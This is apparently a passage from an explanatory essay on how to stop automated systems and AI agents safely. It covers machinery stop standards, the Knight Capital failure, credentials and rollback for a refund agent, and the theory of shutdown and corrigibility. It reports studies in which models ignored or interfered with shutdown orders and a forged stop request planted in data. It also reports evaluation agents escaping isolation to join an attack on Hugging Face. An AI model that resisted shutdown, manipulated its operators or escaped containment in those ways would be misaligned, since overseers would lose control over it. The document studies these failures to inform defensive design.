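Switching a system off is safe only if nothing is moving, hanging or half-finished, and nobody depends on the system. The Waymo cars that halted during San Francisco's power cut hit nothing, but they blocked the streets. Shutdown can also do more direct harm. A crane that lifts scrap iron with an electromagnet drops its load when someone cuts the power. A trading program that shuts down halfway through a hedged purchase leaves its owner exposed to the risk the hedge was meant to offset.

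### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC's *BS EN 60204-1:2018*, the British edition of a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power supplied to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). The online shop's refund agent has no motors, but its credentials play a similar role because it can't pay anyone or send an email without them.

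| Stop category | In a machine | A parallel for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | The shop cancels the agent's credentials, even in the middle of a refund |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the actuators lose power | The harness completes and records the current refund, then the shop cancels the credentials |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the actuators keep their power | The harness completes the current refund and pauses, and the credentials stay valid |

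A controlled stop relies on the control system for a few more seconds, so cutting the power is usually safer if that system may be faulty. Category 1 suits a robot arm that would throw a heavy part if it lost power at full speed. Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but a stray command can set the machine moving again.

According to the IEC, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Power may stay on afterwards only if removing it would create new risks. In that case, something must monitor the standstill and safely cut the power if the machine moves.

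ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) adds principles for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything except protective functions such as fire suppression. Some equipment may have to keep running, such as the magnet that holds a workpiece in place. The stop lasts until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

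The most demanding principle is that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer has to think them through beforehand. The refund agent does not meet this principle if the employee who notices the forged receipts has to wonder what will happen to half-finished refunds. ISO also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, never as a replacement.

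Sometimes it is best to keep a reduced service running. A hospital that distrusts its AI monitor can fall back on simple heart rate alarms, which miss subtle warnings but still catch a cardiac arrest. This option needs a substitute that works without the faulty part. ISO/IEC includes a control's effects on its surroundings in the "cost of control", along with the time, energy and material it uses. A reduced service that protects patients can therefore have a lower cost of control than a complete stop, even if it takes more work to set up.

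### Four mechanisms and the failures they cover

A stop command that passes through a system's ordinary software fails if that software hangs. Designers therefore often give the command a separate channel, such as a button with its own circuit. Feldgoise and colleagues take the emergency systems in refineries as a model. Refinery engineers normally keep the shutdown system separate from the controls that run the plant.

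A separate channel can break unnoticed because nobody normally uses it. Many designs keep a current flowing through the circuit and treat its loss as a stop command, so a cut wire stops the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, similarly required emergency stop devices to favour stopping when they fail. But if both channels share a power supply or a network, one fault can disable both. The channel also can't detect problems, so someone or something has to send the stop command.

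A watchdog is a timer that stops the system when a regular signal fails to arrive. It needs no human decision and covers crashes, frozen programs and broken connections. For machines with wireless controls, IEC requires an automatic stop when the link has been down for a set time, which the designer derives from a risk assessment. Some machines have to reach a particular position before stopping. When the link returns, the machine must not restart by itself.

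The designer has to decide how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose the system sends one signal a second, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. A watchdog that acts after $k$ losses in a row would stop a healthy system about once every $100^k$ seconds. That is roughly every three hours for $k=2$ and every three years for $k=4$, but $k=4$ delays the response to a real failure by two more seconds. Real networks lose signals in clusters, so false stops would be more frequent. A watchdog also does not detect a program that sends its signals on time while doing the wrong thing.

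To guard against the operator's absence, a machine can have what the IEC calls a hold-to-run control, which lets it work only while someone keeps pressing the control. If a train driver faints and lets go, the train stops. The train keeps running if he falls onto the handle, tapes it down or holds it while looking elsewhere. The IEC therefore asks designers to make a related device, the enabling control, hard to defeat, for example by requiring the operator to release it before each new start.

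For a software agent, the equivalent is a "continue" button that someone has to press every ten minutes to keep the agent running. This stops an agent that everyone has forgotten, but people soon learn to press the button without checking what the agent is doing.

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, serves as a backup. A monitor regularly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check. If not, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately.

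Take a warehouse robot that drives at up to $v = 2$ m/s under a neural network. Its simple controller only brakes, at $a = 2$ m/s². If the monitor checks the distance to the next shelf every $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, it may leave the network in charge only while that distance is at least

$$v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

This works without anyone having to understand or verify the network. The protection fails if the distance sensor is wrong, if the floor is wet and the brakes are weaker than assumed, or if a person steps out 80 centimetres ahead. It also requires a boundary that a program can calculate. For a braking robot, that boundary follows from physics, but no formula gives the point at which a conversation with a customer can no longer be rescued.

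In a version for the refund agent that relies on numbers alone, a fixed program could take over if the agent approves more than ten refunds in an hour. The program would pay only refunds for parcels that the carrier has already registered as returned, and queue the rest for an employee. It would never read receipts, so a forged one couldn't affect its decisions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

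Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done similar work, and used a counter to detect when an order was complete.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter to another part of the program and does not retest Power Peg |
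| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code but misses one of eight servers, and no second technician checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 times before trading opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server keeps sending orders for customers whose orders are already complete |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router stays connected to the market |

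During the search, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The new code had reused the setting that once activated Power Peg, so orders with that setting now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own.

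According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically if they exceeded set limits, but the router had no similar mechanism.

### Why harm grows with delay

Let $r(t)$ be the rate of damage at time $t$ after a fault begins. Someone has to detect the fault, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop, which takes $T_{\text{detect}}$, $T_{\text{decide}}$ and $T_{\text{execute}}$. The total harm is the sum of the damage in every moment until then:

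$$H = \int_0^{T} r(t)\,dt, \qquad T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}}$$

If the rate is constant, this reduces to $H = rT$. For Knight, 460 million dollars in 45 minutes comes to about 10 million dollars a minute. This is only an average, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

The mistaken fix probably increased the rate. Suppose, for illustration, that staff removed the new code after 30 minutes and that each server running Power Peg did equal damage. One server for 30 minutes and eight for 15 minutes make 150 server-minutes, so each server-minute cost about 3 million dollars. The rate would then have risen from 3 to 25 million dollars a minute. An untested intervention can increase $r$ even if it is meant to reduce $T$.

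Knight lost most of its time deciding what to do. Senior staff saw the unusual positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from and looked for the cause first. A faster switch would have saved little, but a rule agreed beforehand to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Disconnecting would also have cost money, because the router handled 1 per cent or more of all US share trading and customers' orders would have had to wait. But a broker can estimate that cost in advance, and it is unlikely to have approached the 10 million dollars a minute that Knight was losing.

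An automatic limit stops a system without anyone having to decide to stop it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight built up positions worth 6.65 billion dollars in 45 minutes, an average of almost 2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

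### Trading rules in the United States and the EU

The United States already had a rule against such failures, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 from 2010. It requires brokers with market access to have controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or seem to be duplicates. Brokers must document these controls, review them at least once a year, and have their chief executive certify them. Knight paid 12 million dollars in the first case under this rule (SEC, 2013).

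The certificate was also defective, because Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm's first assessment had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal that a stop mechanism is missing. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require a "kill functionality". An investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel selectively.

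Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone Knight's 4 million completed trades, and a router that is still running can send new orders a moment later. Another EU requirement fits Knight's fault better, because it makes the trading system switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee switches it on again. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and such a shutdown resembles a category 1 stop.

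### Stopping a software agent

The simplest place to stop an agent is between two steps. The harness checks a stop flag before each tool call and ends the loop if someone has set it. The flag has to be outside the model's text, because a model may not obey a written order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check and ordered them to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, carried on in all 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task.

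Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the order to stop in 80 per cent of trials. A program in the harness that ended the loop when the order appeared worked in all 120 trials, with six models. These models are older, and newer ones may obey more often, but the program's reliability hardly depends on the model, because no output leads to an action once the loop has ended.

Stopping between steps is too slow if a step is long. An agent may start a script that issues a thousand refunds, and the script will keep running after the loop ends unless the harness stops it too. Feng and colleagues ask whether to abort or finish the step, which is the choice between categories 0 and 1. Finishing seems better for a single refund, but the harness should abort the script.

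Expiring credentials work like a switch that must be held down to keep the agent's access active. Suppose the payment credential lasts five minutes, and a separate service renews it only while the shop's approval stands. If the shop withdraws its approval, or the renewal service crashes, the agent loses access within five minutes. However, an outage of the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it, including those working properly.

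Limits on spending and on the number of actions matter most where detection is slow. Forty forged refunds an hour, at 45 euros each, cost the shop 30 euros a minute. If its employee needs 120 minutes to notice, five to decide and one to cancel the credential, the shop loses 3,780 euros. Cancelling the credential instantly would save only 30 euros. A daily limit of 500 euros, enforced by the payment company, would stop the agent after eleven refunds, or about 17 minutes, even if nobody noticed. On a busy day after Christmas, the limit would also block refunds to honest customers until an employee raised it.

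Designers can also keep actions reversible for a while by delaying them. The payment company's queue already holds refunds until midnight, and emails could wait ten minutes before being sent. These delays annoy customers slightly, but they allow a late stop to prevent actions that are still waiting.

### A refund without a record

A stop can also arrive at the worst moment, when the payment company has accepted a refund but the shop's records don't show it yet. Suppose the harness handles each refund in five steps:

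1. It writes "45 euros for order 7312, pending" in a log, with a unique key.
2. It sends the request and the key to the payment company.
3. The payment company accepts the refund and replies.
4. The harness changes the log entry to "refunded".
5. The agent emails the customer.

If the employee halts the harness between steps 3 and 4, the entry still reads "pending", just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the agent then tries again, it may pay the customer 90 euros. If it instead assumes the request failed and deletes the entry, the payment will be missing from the shop's books and the customer can claim the refund again.

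*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of blind retry with reconciliation, which records the outcome as uncertain until the other service supplies evidence. Here, the harness would query the payment company for the status of the request with this key. If the refund went through, the harness completes the log entry. If it didn't, an employee can decide whether to send it. If the payment company doesn't answer, the entry stays pending and no one sends a refund.

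The key also helps prevent double payment, because many payment services treat a second request with the same key as a repeat. But a language model that resumes its work may write the request slightly differently, and the server may then treat it as new. The harness should therefore store the exact request and the key itself. The log entry in step 1 is just as important, because without it nobody would know there was anything to check. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) likewise records every tool call as pending before it runs.

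If the receipt was forged, the shop can try to recover its money through a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one but can't erase it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987 and called it a "saga". A long process consists of small transactions, each with its own compensation, and after a failure the system runs the compensations in reverse order.

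*POLAR* (2026) describes two of several recent systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensations when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. *POLAR* objects that people can check the recovery path only after the agent has acted.

Compensating for the forged refund means removing the payment from the queue before midnight, or demanding repayment after midnight, which a fraudster will ignore. A correction can follow a mistaken email, but the customer has still read the first one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes the same weakness in Planarian, a system that saves local files and records compensations for remote changes. Planarian works only if those compensations exist and succeed.

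*Robust Agent Compensation* makes the riskier assumption that a tool has no side effects if no compensation for it can be found. That is fine for a tool that looks up an order but wrong for one that sends email. It seems safer to assume the opposite and require a person's approval for any action without a known compensation.

### Rolling back and restarting

Returning an agent to an earlier point requires restoring both its memory and the state of the files and programs it works on. If the harness restores only the memory, the agent may repeat a refund it has already paid. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and passes on information from the failed attempt. Passing it on helps after an ordinary error, but after an attack the information could include the text that misled the agent, so someone should read it first.

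How far back to go when resuming depends on the system. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of recovering after a tool failed. With the main model, repeating only the interrupted turn used the least energy per completed task. For each type of failure late in a task, this method produced correct results in 27 or 29 of 30 cases, depending on the variant. With two other models, simply resuming after late failures used less energy. The experiment did not include stops by operators. Repeating a turn is safe only if the turn has not changed anything outside the system.

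The evidence on recovery is still thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, all from 2025 or later. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored data was corrupted, or what resources it required. Benchmarks are beginning to appear. *UndoBench* (2026) uses simulated environments to measure recovery separately from skill at the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how agents adapt when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request during a web task.

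Restarting an agent, like restarting a factory machine, should require more approval than stopping it. For machines with a rope that triggers the emergency stop, the 2006 edition of ISO's standard required people to inspect the machine along the rope's whole length before resetting it, to find out why someone had pulled the rope. Before restarting the refund agent, an employee would reconcile every pending entry, find the forged receipts, test the corrected agent on them, and then issue new credentials with lower limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system that similarly can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

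Customers waiting for refunds will press the shop to skip this review. The fixed program that pays for returned parcels reduces that pressure, because most honest customers still get their money while the agent is off.

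## Whether an AI system has reason to accept being stopped

A stop mechanism can fail because of a broken part or a programming error. If the system it is meant to stop pursues a goal, that system may also have a reason to make the mechanism fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". "Reason" here means only that a stop lowers the score by which the system chooses its actions, and the system doesn't need to fear death.

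### Why a stop can count as a loss

Suppose the shop tells its refund agent to clear a backlog of 500 requests by Friday. If an employee pauses the agent on Wednesday, some requests will remain, so the agent does better by its goal if nobody pauses it. An agent will hinder a stop if all of the following hold:

1. It chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. The goal depends on what happens after the moment when someone might stop it.
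3. It expects to achieve more if it keeps running.
4. It can find an action that makes a stop less likely and costs less than the stop would.
5. Its goal gives little or no weight to letting people stop it.

The second premise does not hold for a system without long-term goals. The tool that ranks job applicants scores one application at a time, and running tomorrow would not improve the score it gives this applicant. But the goals need not reach far into the future. If an agent has an hour of work left, stopping it in ten minutes already sets back its goal.

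The third premise can fail too. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down as soon as it can.

Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that staying on serves most goals better than shutting down. Roughly, a system that has shut down has one possible future, while a running one has many, so one of the many will probably suit a randomly chosen goal best. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what serves most goals is little help in predicting how a particular system will behave.

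*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. A 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar assumes that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely, however they rank unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learnt not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He also disputes the fifth premise, because a system's goals may include respect for people's wishes.

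These objections seem to hold against the claim that nearly every capable system will resist being stopped. But they don't show that any particular system will accept being stopped, so a designer still has to make at least one of the five premises false.

### Corrigibility and the search for the right reward

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite the usual incentives to resist them. A corrigible system meets at least four criteria:

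- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The obvious method is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose the refund agent expects 100 points from its normal work. If a shutdown earns 20 points, the agent does better when nobody presses the button. If a shutdown earns 150, it does better when someone does, and it might make mistakes on purpose to get the button pressed. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and that figure has to be adjusted whenever the number of points the agent expects from its normal work changes.

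Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had proposed a correction that keeps the two sides equal, known as utility indifference. If nobody presses the button, the system receives the utility of its normal work, $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives the utility of shutting down, $U_S$, plus

$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Its expected score is then the same either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, but they find two flaws.

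The system won't sacrifice anything to keep the machines it builds stoppable. If it writes the software for a building site's cranes and a stop function would take one extra second, it leaves the function out.

The system can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. Because the correction gives the same score after a press, the system expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

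Soares and colleagues argue that explicit penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the system would still have an incentive to look for something the penalty doesn't cover. They concluded in 2015 that no known solution met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility $U$ but is uncertain what $U$ is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

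Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory is considering a cheaper supplier. It puts the probability that the change would gain the owner 10 at 0.6, and the probability that it would lose her 20 at 0.4. The owner knows which is true. The agent's three options are worth:

- Acting: $E[U] = 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$
- Switching itself off: $0$
- Deferring: $E[\max(U, 0)] = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$

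Deferring to a perfectly informed, rational person is never worse than the alternatives. In every case, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and zero, so the same is true of its average:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The inequality is strict whenever the agent assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss. If the owner stops the agent, the agent learns that the action was bad for her, so being stopped serves the agent's own goal.

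Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the change is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e$$

This beats switching off only while $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the agent is more confident in the new supplier, it tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers only if $e$ is below | Otherwise |
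|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | $6 - 14e$ | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | $9 - 11e$ | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | 2% | Acts without asking |

People who check AI systems can easily exceed these limits. If the owner erred as often as the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, deferring would be worth only about 6.3 to the agent in the middle row, so it would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

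Sometimes a system should not defer. In an example from the same paper, a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

### Objections to the game

A system that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from being stopped. If the purchasing agent puts the probability of a gain at 1, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10(1-e)$, so acting is better if there is any chance that the human will stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this and conclude that designers should keep systems suitably uncertain about their objectives. This uncertainty may be hard to maintain, because a system tends to become more certain as it learns from experience.

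Misspecified beliefs can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the programmers tell the purchasing agent that the owner cares about price and delivery time, but leave out working conditions. If she stops a cheap, fast order because the supplier employs children, the agent's beliefs can't explain her decision, so it may treat the stop as a mistake.

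Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two objections. One is that the agent may not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real system can't be certain that it will update correctly.

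Neth's other objection is that people send misleading signals because they mishear, lie and deceive themselves. In his example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel and thinks every value to the traveller between −10 and 90 is equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable traveller first has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. It may still listen to her, but it would book even if she refused.

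One reply is that ignoring an unreliable person can be rational, as with the toddler. Neth accepts this if the system starts from reasonable beliefs. But the game was supposed to free designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and giving the system the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

One could also reply that systems might still defer in almost every case. Neth answers that a single exception could cause irreversible harm and that misleading signals are common. A designer could at least use a separate program, which would not depend on the agent's beliefs, to require approval for irreversible actions.

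Even when the person overseeing it is rational, an AI system may not always have reason to let that person stop it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant can tell which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. Because each has information the other lacks, it can sometimes be optimal for the assistant not to ask the user.

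The game shows that goal-directed systems don't always have to resist being stopped, because they can have a reason to accept it. But it doesn't show that a particular system will have that reason, because this depends on beliefs that nobody can easily inspect in a large neural network.

### What a system learns from interruptions

In the cases so far, the system has worked out in advance what it would lose by being stopped. A learning system can also develop an aversion to being stopped through trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem.

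In one example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor work done first. In other settings, a robot might learn to avoid the person or disable the shutdown button.

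Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on its learning rule. Two common rules estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward $r$ and the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

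$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, even if the robot doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes. When a person interrupts the robot outside, that action is a shutdown worth 0 instead of a delivery worth 1. Without discounting, Sarsa therefore values going outside at 0.5, while Q-learning still values it at 1. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, namely using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

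The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so the button can't be allowed to work every time during early learning. The probability that it works has to rise towards 1. A designer might accept this in a simulator, but is unlikely to accept it for a robot working beside a saw.

The robot also learns nothing from the reason for the interruption, so it will keep going out in the rain and someone will have to keep stopping it. Safe interruptibility prevents a bias that comes from past interruptions. But a language model may already have read about shutdown in its training data, so preventing that one bias may not be enough.

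### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley returns to the general problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

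Thorstad sets out one of the theorems in detail. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the results of manipulating the button but not about the manipulation itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a button press, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. Perez points out an uncomfortable trade-off in Thornley's results. Patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

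Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent asked to stop learns that continuing may be harmful, and if it respects people's wishes, it will also consider disobedience bad in itself.

This is a good answer for an agent that has received a request and cares about the person making it, but it is less reassuring about an agent that acts before anyone asks. Thorstad's argument is also mainly about existential catastrophe, where the reasons to stop are overwhelming. An agent has a much weaker reason to stop when a shop pauses it to check a few receipts.

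Thornley himself proposes removing the preference on which the theorem depends. His agents would have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers two coins to one if both options take five minutes, but has no preference between running for five minutes and running for ten. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within the chosen length.

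Thorstad criticises the loss of performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run a thousand, the agent still chooses the short run half the time. How much this matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. The refund agent would lose little, because the shop decides when it runs, but a space probe that has to keep its own batteries charged might lose a lot.

### Stopping without the system's cooperation

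Tests from 2025 and 2026, all in artificial settings, found that some models ignored or interfered with shutdown. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, three models did so in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven newer models with a way to verify the request failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task. These results don't show that any model values its own survival. The models had unfinished tasks, and in Schlatter's experiment, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for two of the three models, though only to 72 per cent for the third.

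Even the lower rates are too high for an emergency stop, and a model that obeys readily can also be stopped by a forged request. When Biyani and colleagues hid a forged request in the data Gemini 3.1 Pro was reading, and the model had no way to verify requests, it stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for a forged request, but it was among the models most likely to ignore genuine ones.

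*Human Control* (2023) divides the shutdown problem into a chain of events: the system acts, a person gives an instruction, the system decides whether to obey, and it either shuts down or doesn't. A separate stop channel removes the decision whether to obey, so nobody has to know whether the model would have agreed. Training the model on whose instructions take priority can still help it finish its records before the stop, but the stop should work without that training.

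Soares and colleagues would consider this insufficient, because they think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. A system more intelligent than people might find a way around the barriers. That is a good reason to keep working on incentives, but engineers can already test whether cancelling a credential stops an agent's payments, while no comparable test can establish what a model would prefer in every situation.

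A separate stop channel also doesn't control what the system does before anyone gives an instruction, and that can affect whether the instruction ever comes. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would pass their test perfectly. The agent should therefore not be permitted to change its own stop mechanism, and the operator's logs should come from the harness or the payment company, not from the agent's account of its own work.

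## Measuring how reliable a takeover is

An engineer can test in a minute whether cancelling a credential stops the refund agent's payments. But the test doesn't cover the rest of a real emergency, in which a person first has to notice the problem and open the right page, and afterwards has to confirm that the agent has stopped.

### Five steps that all have to succeed

A takeover has five steps. When the refund agent accepts forged receipts, they are:

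1. Notice: an employee sees that the agent is approving suspicious refunds.
2. Decide: she concludes that someone has to stop it.
3. Reach the control point: she logs in to the shop's account with the payment company.
4. Execute: she cancels the credential, and the payment company rejects further requests.
5. Confirm the safe state: she checks that no more refunds are going out.

A step succeeds only if it leaves enough of the time budget for the steps after it. If the letters $N$, $D$, $R$, $E$ and $C$ stand for success at each step, and the vertical bar means "given that", the probability of a complete takeover is

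$$P(N)\;P(D\mid N)\;P(R\mid N,D)\;P(E\mid N,D,R)\;P(C\mid N,D,R,E)$$

If a takeover has five independent steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time and fails almost one time in four. For the takeover to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The steps are rarely equally reliable. If the employee notices the problem in time in 60 per cent of cases and every other step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the takeover succeeds in just under 60 per cent of cases. A perfect switch would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas raising the chance of noticing to 70 per cent would add about ten points.

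The probabilities have to be conditional because the cause of the emergency can also affect the later steps. The payment company's login page may work 99.9 per cent of the time, but if a network failure made the agent misbehave, the page may be down when the employee needs it. Someone who tests each step separately under normal conditions and multiplies the results will probably overestimate how reliable the takeover is.

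### Why most alarms can be false

Nobody can read every conversation a large AI service handles, so noticing the dangerous ones usually depends on an automatic detector. Suppose ten of a million conversations are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 per cent of those and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous sessions | 9.9 | 0.1 |
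| 999,990 harmless sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 1{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of all sessions correctly, but harmless sessions are so common that even a tiny error rate among them produces a hundred times as many alarms as the dangerous sessions do.

At five minutes each, checking every alarm takes about 84 hours. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 per cent of the time, and a tired reviewer may do the same. Making the detector more sensitive can therefore raise the probability of noticing a problem but lower the probability that anyone decides to act.

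If a second check passes on 95 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about nine real alarms and ten false ones remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Where a pause does little harm and is easy to undo, the service can also pause all 1,010 sessions automatically and let people decide which to resume. That would inconvenience one customer in a thousand, which seems acceptable for a shopping assistant but not for a hospital's patient monitor.

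### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had disabled some safeguards for these evaluations and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

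Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and sees agents reaching the internet |
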